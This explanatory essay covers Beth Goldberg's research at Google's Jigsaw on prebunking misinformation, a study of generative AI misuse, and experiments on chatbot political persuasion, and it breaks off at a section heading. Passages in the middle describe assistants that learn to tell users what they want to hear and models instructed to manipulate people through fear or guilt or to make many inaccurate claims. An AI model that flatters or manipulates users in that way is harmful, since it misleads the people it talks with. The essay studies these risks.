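# Beth Goldberg on generative AI, persuasion and the information ecosystem

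## Beth Goldberg's work and the ideas behind it

Beth Goldberg studies how online content misleads people and what helps them resist it. She leads research at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and teaches at Yale University's Jackson School of Global Affairs. Since 2023 much of her work has dealt with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. She and her co-authors argue that these models make deceptive material easier to produce but could also help large groups talk more productively. Her interviews and talks in 2023 and 2024 mostly concerned a defence called prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or manipulation technique, and showing how it works, before they meet it.

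Sources differ on her exact title. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's profile *Beth Goldberg*, written for its 2025 meeting, and InnovateUS's *Listening to the Public with AI* (2025), which announced a December workshop, both list her as Head of Research & Development. Stanford Impact Labs' profile *Beth Goldberg*, undated but online in August 2026, lists her as Head of Research & Design, which is probably her current title. She is also a Senior Fellow and Lecturer at Yale, where she taught graduate students about misinformation in 2024. The Stanford profile now lists her teaching subject as "Manipulation & AI".

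She came to this from human rights work. Before Jigsaw she managed programmes for the US State Department with Freedom House, a democracy advocacy group. The programmes covered digital security, investigative journalism and access to information under authoritarian governments, according to the League of Women Voters of Maine's *Let's Talk About Digital Threats to Democracy* (2024), the notice for a talk she gave. She also worked with Amnesty International and with Namati, a legal aid organisation, documenting abuses and helping people get legal support. She was a consultant at Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, according to the Budapest Forum's profile *Beth Goldberg*. She has degrees in international politics and Arabic from Georgetown, and in global affairs and business from Yale. Her earlier work on censorship and surveillance may help explain her interest in a method that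 doesn't delete anything, but this is a guess based on her CV.

### Jigsaw

Jigsaw began as Google Ideas, a kind of in-house think tank. Reisinger (2016) reported in *Google’s Plan To Fight ‘Violent Extremism’* that Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, renamed it in February 2016 and made Jared Cohen, a former State Department official, its president. For some years Jigsaw sat beside Google under Alphabet. It moved into Google around the start of 2020 but kept its day-to-day independence, according to a report by *The Information* cited by 9to5Google (2020).

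The unit builds tools and runs research. Its best-known free service, Project Shield, protects news outlets, election monitors and campaign websites against attackers who flood a site with traffic until it fails. Another, Perspective, scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw will end that service after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The unit's newer work is about public consultation. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, for example, it helped synthesise the ideas and votes of nearly 8,000 residents, PBS reported.

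Jigsaw's description of its purpose has changed along with its tools. It used to speak of "confronting threats to open societies", namely censorship, harassment, disinformation and violent extremism. Stanford Impact Labs' profile *Jigsaw* describes an incubator whose technologies "give people greater agency in the world around them". Goldberg's own publications move in a similar direction, from defending against manipulation towards improving public conversation.

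### Four terms

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), Goldberg and her co-authors define misinformation as false information, whatever the intention of the person spreading it, and disinformation as false or misleading information spread in order to cause harm. After the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, social media users shared video of the 2020 explosion in Beirut as footage of a nuclear blast that the earthquake had set off. A person who reposted it in good faith was spreading misinformation. As an example of disinformation, the chapter describes how Octavian, in ancient Rome, smeared his rival Mark Antony with short slogans stamped on coins.

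The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what the sender was thinking. Whoever first put the false caption on the Beirut video may have wanted to frighten people or may have made a mistake, and a stranger looking at the post can't tell which. If defenders have to establish intent before they act, they will be slow.

The other pair of terms concerns how a message influences its audience. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as a general category that includes rational persuasion and manipulation. Goldberg did not write this paper, but it shares several authors with her own. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a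 person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

In a chapter by other members of the team, Gabriel and colleagues illustrate rational persuasion and manipulation with an AI fitness assistant. An assistant that explains what exercise does for the heart is persuading its user rationally. If it shows a pop-up urging the user to keep working out to be "date ready", it is manipulating them, because it exploits worries about body image to keep them using the app.

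Nothing in that pop-up is false. Manipulation is therefore a different problem from misinformation, though the two often occur together. People can manipulate others with a true story, or sincerely pass on an error to a friend without manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues follow the common philosophical view that manipulation is wrong in itself, although other considerations can outweigh that wrong. On this view, rational persuasion is normally acceptable, but it can still end badly. In their example, someone takes good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since a human fitness coach may cite the science and shame the client in the same session.

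This matters for prebunking because the videos Jigsaw has promoted mostly teach people to notice manipulation. A viewer who notices it still has to work out whether the message's claim is true.

### How inoculation works

The psychology behind prebunking goes back to the early 1960s, when the social psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a disease after being vaccinated. His idea became known as inoculation theory.

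The process starts by warning people that someone will try to mislead them and describing how they might do it. People seldom prepare to defend a belief that they don't expect anyone to attack, so the warning gives them a reason to pay attention. They then see a weakened example of the misleading argument, which has to be recognisable enough for them to identify the real thing later but too weak to convince them. Finally, a refutation explains what is wrong with the example. This gives them a counter-argument that, if the theory is right, they can use again when they meet a stronger version.

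The analogy holds only when all three parts are present, but people sometimes use "inoculation" more loosely. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), for instance, describes a platform on which people judge whether texts are real or machine-made, and suggests that repeated exposure to AI-generated content may act as inoculation. Exposure alone supplies the dose without the warning or the refutation. It may still teach people something, but McGuire's theory gives no particular reason to expect that.

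A prebunk can address one specific claim. For example, if election officials expect a rumour that voting has moved to the following day, they can warn voters that they may receive such a message, show them what it will look like, and explain that only the election office sets the date. This approach is precise, but somebody has to guess the rumour in advance and publicly state that it is false. Publicly calling a claim false is easy when it concerns a polling date and much harder when it concerns immigration or vaccines.

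The alternative is to prebunk a technique. In *Google’s now will be ‘prebunking’ online misinformation*, an Associated Press report on Jigsaw's campaigns, Klepper (2023) lists fear-mongering, scapegoating, false comparisons, exaggeration and missing context as the usual techniques to prebunk. Scapegoating means blaming a group for a problem that it did not cause or that has many causes.

An invented example shows how a video on scapegoating might work. A caption warns that some posts try to make you angry with a group of people so that you stop asking what went wrong. In a cartoon village, the bakery has run out of bread. A man tells the queue that the accordion players have eaten it all, and the queue turns on them. The picture freezes, and a narrator names the trick and explains that the oven broke down that morning and nobody had checked. The narrator then suggests that next time, viewers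 ask what actually connects the group to the problem.

The warning is in the caption, the refutation is in the narrator's explanation, and the dose is weak because viewers have no strong feelings about accordion players. For the same reason, the video could run in a divided country without offending either side. The drawback is that viewers must apply the lesson themselves. When a post weeks later blames a real minority for a housing shortage, they have to notice that it resembles the video's story about the bread.

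Real campaigns sometimes mix the two types. In autumn 2022 Google ran videos in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia that explained manipulation techniques used in false claims about Ukrainian refugees. This made the lesson easier for viewers to apply to real claims, but it also brought the videos closer to a current political argument.

Both types differ from debunking, which corrects a false claim after people have seen it. Klepper writes that journalists' fact checks are effective, but that they take a lot of labour, many people never read them, and they won't convince anyone who already distrusts journalists. A short video is cheaper and can reach millions as an advertisement.

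### What her employer has at stake

Goldberg works for a company that runs a video platform, sells advertising and builds AI models. This is relevant to judging her proposals, which concern all three businesses.

Prebunking is the clearest case. It runs as advertising, partly on YouTube, and Goldberg presented this as a strength, telling the Associated Press that "using ads as a vehicle to counter a disinformation technique is pretty novel." Jigsaw has also bought space on Facebook and TikTok, so not all of the spending goes back to Google. Prebunking leaves viewers to resist disinformation themselves, and YouTube does not have to take down videos, rule on whether claims are true or change what it recommends. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist and a leading expert on inoculation, said in the same report that technology companies like the method because it avoids subjects that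 are easy to politicise. He was not independent of those companies, since he had worked with Google on its campaign and was advising Meta.

Google's share of the authors varies across these publications. All six researchers who wrote *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) have Google affiliations, as do five of the six who wrote the misinformation chapter in Gabriel and colleagues. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) has 27 authors, seven of them from Google. The rest include academics, activists and staff of Reddit and the *New York Times*. The misuse study drew part of its data from a proprietary monitoring tool, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its search.

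These papers do criticise the industry. Goldberg and colleagues write that systems built to maximise engagement can let small groups of extreme users crowd out the moderate majority, which is a criticism of how advertising-funded platforms generally work. The misinformation chapter similarly criticises algorithms that reward engagement. It names X, Facebook and TikTok there but not YouTube, although a later passage gives "what video to watch next" as an example of a recommendation. The omission proves little by itself, but such gaps are worth looking for, because the risk with company research is less that its findings are false than that it examines some remedies closely and discusses others only in general terms.

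### The record since 2023

Most of what carries Goldberg's name is joint work, and her position in the author lists ranges from first to fortieth. The remarks that are hers alone are short. In date order:

- **13 February 2023.** Klepper interviews her as Google prepares a prebunking campaign in Germany. Besides the sentence about ads, she says that there is "a real appetite for solutions" and that her team is excited about the results. The comparison of misinformation to a virus, in the same article, is van der Linden's.
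- **April 2024.** Gabriel and colleagues publish their long paper on AI assistants, meaning systems that converse in ordinary language and carry out tasks for a user. Goldberg is 40th of 57 authors overall and fifth of six on chapter 16, the one on misinformation. She is not an author of the chapter on persuasion and manipulation.
- **23 April 2024.** She gives an online talk on prebunking for the League of Women Voters of Maine. The organisers' notice puts Jigsaw's work on prebunking videos at four years by then.
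- **25 April 2024.** Table.Media's *Beth Goldberg of Google/Jigsaw* (2024), an interview ahead of the European elections, takes its headline from her remark that "the information environment before and after elections is often very volatile". The first question asks her to define prebunking.
- **June 2024.** Marchal and colleagues publish their study of about 200 reported cases of generative AI misuse. Goldberg is fifth of six authors. Nahema Marchal and Rachel Xu, a Jigsaw colleague, share the lead.
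- **December 2024.** Goldberg and colleagues publish the paper on digital public squares, which grew out of a meeting in New York that April. She is first of 27 authors, and since the other 26 appear in alphabetical order, the placing marks her as the lead. Of the three papers, this is the best guide to her own priorities.
- **14 May 2025.** She speaks on the main stage in Copenhagen, in a fifteen-minute session with the journalist Jeanne Meserve. The title, in the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Leveraging AI for Conversations At Scale*, has nothing to do with prebunking.
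- **3 December 2025.** With Ben Peterson, who directs the planning commission in Bowling Green, she leads a workshop for InnovateUS on using AI to process public comments. The announcement promises to cover the risks as well, and says that AI should complement human judgment in civic engagement rather than replace it.

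## How generative AI changes misinformation and manipulation

Goldberg and her co-authors conclude in their study of AI misuse that generative AI has mostly made old forms of manipulation cheaper and opened them to more people. In their chapter on misinformation, they argue that AI assistants add newer risks, because an assistant may talk with the same person day after day and gain their trust. The first argument rests on reported cases, while the second is mostly a forecast. Other researchers doubt that either development will sway many voters.

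### What people did with the tools in 2023 and 2024

Marchal and colleagues, including Goldberg, studied AI misuse using media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, whereas much of the earlier research relied on hypothetical scenarios. They found the reports with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and through manual keyword searches. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 191 cases remained. They included deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems but excluded accidents, such as a chatbot making up a fact.

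The team drew up a first list of tactics from existing research. Two authors then read every report independently and noted the tactics it described. They revised the list as they found new patterns, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Where a report gave enough detail, they also recorded who was responsible, whom they targeted and what they wanted. Motives are hard to infer from a news story, and the team calls its judgments about them an "educated guess".

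The finished list has nineteen tactics. Nine are attacks on AI systems themselves, and nearly all the examples of these came from researchers looking for weaknesses. The other ten exploit what the systems can do, and they account for almost nine in ten of the tactics recorded. Marchal and colleagues counted these ten as follows:

| Tactic | What it involves | Times recorded | Of these, to sway opinion |
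|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acting as a real person, for instance with a cloned voice | 55 | 20 |
| Scaling and amplification | Automating the production or spread of content | 34 | 5 |
| Sockpuppeting | Running invented online personas | 31 | 12 |
| Falsification | Faking evidence, such as documents or pictures of events | 29 | 14 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Making sexual images of a real adult | 22 | 1 |
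| Appropriated likeness | Altering a real person's image or other features | 20 | 12 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Copying someone's work without permission | 11 | 0 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Making sexual images of children | 9 | 0 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailoring content to particular people | 5 | 2 |
| Counterfeit | Passing off an imitation of a brand or work as real | 3 | 0 |

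People used impersonation about as often for fraud as for politics. Robocalls imitated Joe Biden's voice, apparently to keep New Hampshire voters at home, and a finance worker sent $25 million to scammers after a video call with AI copies of several colleagues.

Swaying public opinion was the most common goal, at about 27% (66 of the 249 recorded tactics), followed by making money (21%) and fraud (18%). These percentages are shares of tactics, although the paper describes them as shares of cases, so a case that combined three tactics counts three times. Many of the political examples were emotive images about divisive subjects such as war or economic decline. Party staff and state-sponsored groups both made such images. In Philadelphia, a sheriff's consultants filled her campaign website with invented news stories that made her look good.

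Most of these cases took little technical skill. People used widely available tools roughly as their developers intended, to produce realistic pictures, voices and text. Forgery and fake supporters are much older than generative AI, but Marchal and colleagues conclude that the technology has changed the costs and incentives of using them. They also describe uses that break no rule but may still deceive, such as when a politician uses AI to speak to voters in languages the politician doesn't know, without disclosing it.

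Press reports are an imperfect basis for the finding about skill. The team acknowledges that journalists favour sensational stories, and a covert operation that works well may never be reported. Clumsy misuse gets caught, so news stories probably make misuse look clumsier than it is. The collection also includes only cases that involved AI, with no matching set of older cases, so it can't show how far costs fell or how many people took up manipulation as a result, though both plausibly happened to some extent. The team also didn't measure whether anyone believed the fakes.

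### Four risks from AI assistants

The misinformation chapter discusses future assistants that can plan, remember and act for their users. Goldberg and her co-authors describe four ways these assistants could damage the information ecosystem, by which they mean roughly everything a society uses to produce, spread and judge information.

One risk is misplaced trust in AI assistants. People more readily believe what they hear from friends and family, and companies can design assistants that inspire similar confidence. Some users already treat them as friends or romantic partners. But the language models behind these assistants sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which can mislead users even when no one intends to deceive them. Users who don't know how the system produces its answers have little reason to check them.

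One-sided answers arise instead from how developers train the models. Typically, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. An assistant trained this way and given data about its user may learn to say what that user wants to hear. Someone who suspects that an election was stolen might get facts selected to support that suspicion, become more certain of it and be harder to correct. If this happens to millions of people with different suspicions, they lose the common ground they need to argue with one another.

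Shared knowledge can erode even if nobody trusts an assistant. As people use assistants to write and publish, plausible but poor material accumulates online, and reliable information becomes harder to find and verify. Some readers will believe the bad material, while others will start to doubt everything, including what is true. They may then turn to an assistant to judge what is reliable, which would narrow the range of ideas they come across.

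General doubt also helps people who have something to hide. Goldberg and her co-authors use the established term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake or AI-generated. This excuse becomes more believable as the public learns how good AI fakes are. Marchal and colleagues cite an Indian politician who said scandalous audio clips were AI fakes. Whoever published such clips then has to prove they are real, which is slow and expensive.

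Hypertargeted disinformation is the most alarming of the four. A propagandist who gained control of an assistant could use what it knows about each user to choose arguments that play on that person's fears. The assistant could repeat those arguments over months of ordinary conversation, and repetition tends to make false claims more believable. Outsiders such as researchers and journalists would struggle to notice the campaign because, unlike posts on a public page, the exchanges would be private and worded differently each time.

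The misuse study found little like this. Targeting and personalisation accounted for five of the 249 recorded tactics, and only counterfeiting was rarer among the ten ways of exploiting AI. Some of the political examples were fairly mild, such as an AI caller that discussed issues with voters. The chapter is about future assistants and the study covers the tools of 2023 and early 2024, so the two don't contradict each other. Private targeting is also the kind of misuse reporters are least likely to see. Still, propagandists could already tailor messages with AI during those months, and there is little sign that many did.

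Goldberg and her co-authors acknowledge that some scholars think the prevalence of misinformation on social media has been exaggerated, and that research hasn't settled whether or how online misinformation shapes political beliefs. They also cite studies in which recommendation algorithms affected what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political beliefs. If false posts seldom change beliefs, producing them more cheaply may not matter very much.

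### The sceptics' case

Sacha Altay, one of the doubters cited in the chapter, has since co-written the fullest statement of this view, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025). It argues that warnings about generative AI and elections overlook what political scientists already know about persuasion. Voters already have party loyalties, group identities and interests, and a new message has to compete with them. The paper cites Kalla and Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and estimated that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 online ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

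Goldberg and her co-authors stress how little it now costs to produce misinformation. Simon and Altay reply that production never limited misinformation. Anyone could already lie in plain text or put a false caption on an old photograph, and the internet held far more falsehoods than people had time to read. Attention is scarce, and AI doesn't create more of it. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it supports something they already think, so a crude fake is good enough for them. Everyone else cares more about the source than the picture quality, so a shaky phone video that the BBC has checked will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

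Their evidence from the 2024 elections supports the same conclusion. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) in the British general election. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's major elections. Politicians kept misleading voters by ordinary means. "We didn’t need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections", said Ritu Kapur, an Indian media entrepreneur, because politicians were spreading plenty of it themselves. Simon and Altay think politicians' readiness to lie and break democratic norms mattered much more than AI did.

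They are also skeptical of concerns about the liar's dividend. They accept that the risk is real and that there is limited evidence that it works for politicians. But they argue that politicians have always denied inconvenient facts, and that whether a denial succeeds depends mainly on how much the audience already trusts the person making it. Investigators can also check a disputed recording against witnesses and other footage.

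Counts of viral fakes include only the AI content that fact-checkers notice, and well-written AI text is easy to miss. Simon and Altay say that better data are needed, and that the evidence rules out large, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. That seems right for 2024. It is harder to say whether studies of advertising are a good guide to the effects of chatbots, which can reply to the people they are trying to persuade.

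They argue that there is little reason to expect chatbots to talk people into new political views, because there is little evidence that even long-term partners do this to each other, close as they are. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike chatbot users, people choosing a partner tend to pick someone who already agrees with them, which leaves few disagreements for an argument to settle.

### What happens when people argue with chatbots

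Several large experiments, none of them by Goldberg, bear directly on this. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

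The conversations with a model persuaded people, and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. That limits what we can learn from the older research on adverts, since an advert can't respond to an objection.

The team also tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. The most effective was telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of further movement. Personalising the messages by giving models a participant's views, and in some versions details such as age and party, added only 0.4 points on average and never as much as one point.

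These results count against the "hypertargeted" part of the chapter's fourth risk. A propagandist with a good chatbot would gain more from having it produce many arguments than from building a psychological profile of each voter. The results also support the misuse study's claim about access. After extra training that rewarded persuasive replies, a small model that anyone could download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time.

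Across the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate.

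The evidence suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a mild test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the team also found that conversations with more false claims were no more convincing than others with the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many claims as it can.

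Follow-up work again suggests that AI's persuasive advantage comes from the volume of claims it makes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

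Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt as well informed after false claims as after true ones. Simon and Altay had compared chatbot errors to the mistakes of friends and colleagues, which people generally handle without trouble, but in these conversations, at least, participants didn't handle the errors well. Judging by the experiments, misplaced trust looks like the most serious of the chapter's four risks.

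These results also make it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes appears to be giving reasons, and many of them may be good. But if a third are false and the user can't tell which, the conversation resembles rational persuasion without the trustworthy evidence it should rest on.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but didn't ask for those techniques and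 told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when not told to. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, and by similar amounts. In the other two topics, explicit manipulation had an advantage on some measures but often made no difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

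Akbulut and colleagues summarise experiments by Lin and colleagues with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, which also found that chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Manipulation, in the sense of exploiting people's biases, may therefore not be what makes chatbots effective. It may still be wrong even when it fails, but a developer who screened only for scare tactics would miss most of what changes people's opinions.

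The DeepMind results varied a good deal by subject and country. The model had the most influence on investment choices and the least on health, and people in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. In the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The studies also leave out people who use AI to make deceptive content for others, though such uses made up most of the cases in the misuse study.

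### From the laboratory to an election

People who change their answers on a rating scale may not change their vote, but there is evidence that chatbots can affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

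The effects fade, however. When the same researchers went back to participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation in spring would do little for a candidate in November. Regular conversations might do more, so the chapter's concern about repeated contact with an assistant looks better founded than its concern about targeting. However, these experiments didn't test months of daily use.

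The sceptics' best remaining argument is that persuasive chatbots may not reach many voters. The median conversation in the 2026 opinion experiments with human persuaders lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for a paid study. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without a campaign having to win their attention. The danger from these chatbots depends on who controls their instructions. Simon and Altay consider a hostile takeover unlikely, and expect that a company that slanted its own chatbot would usually be caught. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues are more worried about the companies, which could tilt a political contest by deciding what their models will and won't argue for.

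None of these experiments tracked voters through the US midterms of November 2026, so they can't show whether AI changed any result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that campaigns and covert influence operations are now reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Counting viral deepfakes, as researchers did in 2024, would miss those conversations. To measure their effect, researchers would need to know which voters had them, how long they lasted and how those people then voted.

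## Whether prebunking can keep up with AI-made content

Prebunking could in principle keep up with AI-made falsehoods because it doesn't have to answer them one at a time, but the evidence that it does so in practice is thin. Researchers have mostly measured whether people can name a trick when asked, and the gains outside the laboratory have usually been small.

Prebunking might keep up with AI-made content because new false claims often reuse old manipulation techniques. A language model can write a new false claim every few seconds, faster than fact-checkers can check them. But a post that blames refugees for high rents and another that blames them for hospital queues both use scapegoating, whether a person or a model wrote them. One lesson on scapegoating might therefore cover claims that nobody has made yet. The lesson can also run as an advertisement, which is the part of the method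 that Goldberg called "pretty novel".

In their study of AI misuse, Goldberg and her co-authors suggest extending prebunking to AI-enabled deception. Developers can prevent some misuse by changing the model, for instance by removing toxic material from its training data. But many deceptions work because people reasonably expect a colleague on a video call to be real. The team argues that technical measures help only somewhat in such cases, and that users need protection of their own. They didn't test this use of prebunking, and the evidence they cite for prebunking is a 2022 study of ordinary manipulation techniques.

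### The 2022 experiments

Most later claims about prebunking videos come from that study, which Goldberg co-wrote. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating and personal attacks.

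In six online experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a clip about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique covered in the video. People who had seen the video were better at telling which posts used the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means that the average viewer did better than about 69% of the comparison group. The videos had less influence on which posts people trusted or said they would share, and the scapegoating video had no statistically significant effect on either.

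The team then ran two of the stronger videos as YouTube ads in the United States for 15 days. Within a day of watching, some viewers got a single question about which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two choices. Of the 22,632 people who answered, about half had not seen either video. Those who had seen one were about 5% better at picking the right technique than those who had not.

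This fell just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding (0.09 on their scale, against a threshold of 0.10). The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* gives a more favorable comparison, citing Google's figure that YouTube advertising typically raises brand awareness by no more than 1%.

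A less obvious weakness is that every headline in the YouTube test used a manipulation technique. Someone who had merely become more likely to answer "emotional language" would have scored as well as someone who had learned to recognise it. The online experiments included neutral posts, so they are better evidence of learning.

### From people reached to people helped

The YouTube figures allow a rough calculation of what such a campaign achieves:

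- YouTube showed the ads to about 5.4 million people.
- Of these, 967,347 (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds.
- If the 5% gain means five more correct answers per hundred viewers, about 48,000 extra people could recognise a technique the next day.

That is a little under 1% of the people reached. At five cents per view, each extra person cost about a dollar, which is cheap if the lesson is useful. But this estimate is reliable only if the people who answered the question were typical, and they were probably more attentive than those who didn't. YouTube offered the question to a random 30% of viewers, or roughly 290,000 people, and only 11,432 answered.

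The calculation also doesn't show whether those 48,000 people went on to reject false claims or share fewer of them. The researchers had no data on sharing, and the typical viewer answered about 18 hours after seeing the ad. Jigsaw's *Info Interventions* cites the same study for the claim that 73% of people who watched a prebunking video "were more likely to consistently spot misinformation online". The study can't support "consistently", because each YouTube user answered one question and the online participants rated posts in a single sitting.

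### The campaigns

Jigsaw took the method abroad that autumn. Google's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes six videos on two stories about Ukrainian refugees, one that blamed the refugees for the cost of living and another that presented them as violent. The videos got 38 million views in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Klepper reported that the effect was greatest in Poland and that researchers found little or none in Slovakia, possibly because Google had dubbed the videos into Slovak instead of making new ones.

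Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, ran the later campaigns with Google and Jigsaw. Its *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* gives comparable results for these campaigns from surveys of people who had seen the ads.

| Campaign | Target audience | Techniques | Average gain in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, summer 2023 | Ages 18–55 | Missing context, whataboutism, fear-mongering | 5.4% |
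| Indonesia, late 2023 | Ages 18–34 in Java | Discrediting, missing context, emotional manipulation | 1.8% |
| European Union, May–June 2024 | Ages 45 and over | Scapegoating, missing context, discrediting | 1.5% |
| Ukraine, from July 2024 | Ages 18–55, later older people too | Emotional manipulation, missing context, fake grassroots movements | 8.7% |

Publicity for the campaigns has sometimes confused their reach with their effectiveness. *Tackling Misinformation by Preempting It* (2024), the League of Women Voters of Maine's notice for Goldberg's talk that April, said that the Indonesian campaign had "protected over 90 million Indonesians from election misinformation". With a gain of 1.8%, about 1.6 million people in an audience of 90 million would have got better at recognising a technique. The 90 million is also hard to reconcile with Moonshot's figures, which put the combined reach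 of the German, Indonesian and EU campaigns at over 170 million people, with the EU campaign accounting for about 120 million.

The EU campaign was the largest. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* estimates that the campaign improved the skills of 1.5 million people, or roughly one in 80 of the 120 million reached. Moonshot calculated this by multiplying each video's gain by the number of people it reached and adding the results. The 120 million also matches the sum of the videos' separate audiences, so anyone who saw two videos may be counted twice.

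### A closer test of the EU videos

Three months after the election, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested the EU videos under more controlled conditions in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*. They showed 19,735 people aged 45 and over either one of the videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Participants then judged a mix of manipulative and ordinary posts.

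Participants rated how manipulative each post was on a seven-point scale. The 50-second videos widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and ordinary posts by only 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, and two of the three 20-second versions made no detectable difference. Reassuringly, viewers didn't rate ordinary posts as more manipulative than the control group did.

Results were less reassuring on a second task, in which participants had to name the technique in each post or choose "none of the above". After all six videos, viewers did better on manipulative posts but worse on ordinary ones, where they more often saw techniques that weren't there. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers on the list may have confused people because they named techniques the videos hadn't explained.

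They nevertheless report that "technique discernment" improved for every video, by up to 0.38 standard deviations. This depends on an odd formula that subtracts the share of correct answers on ordinary posts from the share on manipulative posts, so a viewer who wrongly labels more ordinary posts as manipulative gets a higher score. The separate results are more informative. With the 50-second scapegoating video, recognition of scapegoating rose by 0.36 while accuracy on ordinary posts fell by 0.20, which still looks like a net gain. With the 20-second version, recognition rose by 0.21 and accuracy fell by 0.19, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out.

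All the videos made people more willing to share ordinary posts, but the longer scapegoating video also made them slightly more willing to share posts that scapegoated someone. Moonshot had written that its videos were "effective in all EU nations in our study". In the published paper, separate analyses of the twelve countries found that manipulativeness ratings improved in only five, although some national samples were too small to detect an effect of this size.

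Tests of other videos have raised the same worry about distrust. *Tune in to the prebunking network* describes a test of three videos on logical fallacies with 1,603 people. Only one, on misrepresenting an opponent's argument, made viewers better at telling fallacious posts from sound ones. Another, on "moving the goalposts", seems to have made its viewers more distrustful of both. Prebunking doesn't always do this, but the risk is real enough that every new video needs testing on honest as well as manipulative content.

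### Whether the lesson lasts and changes behaviour

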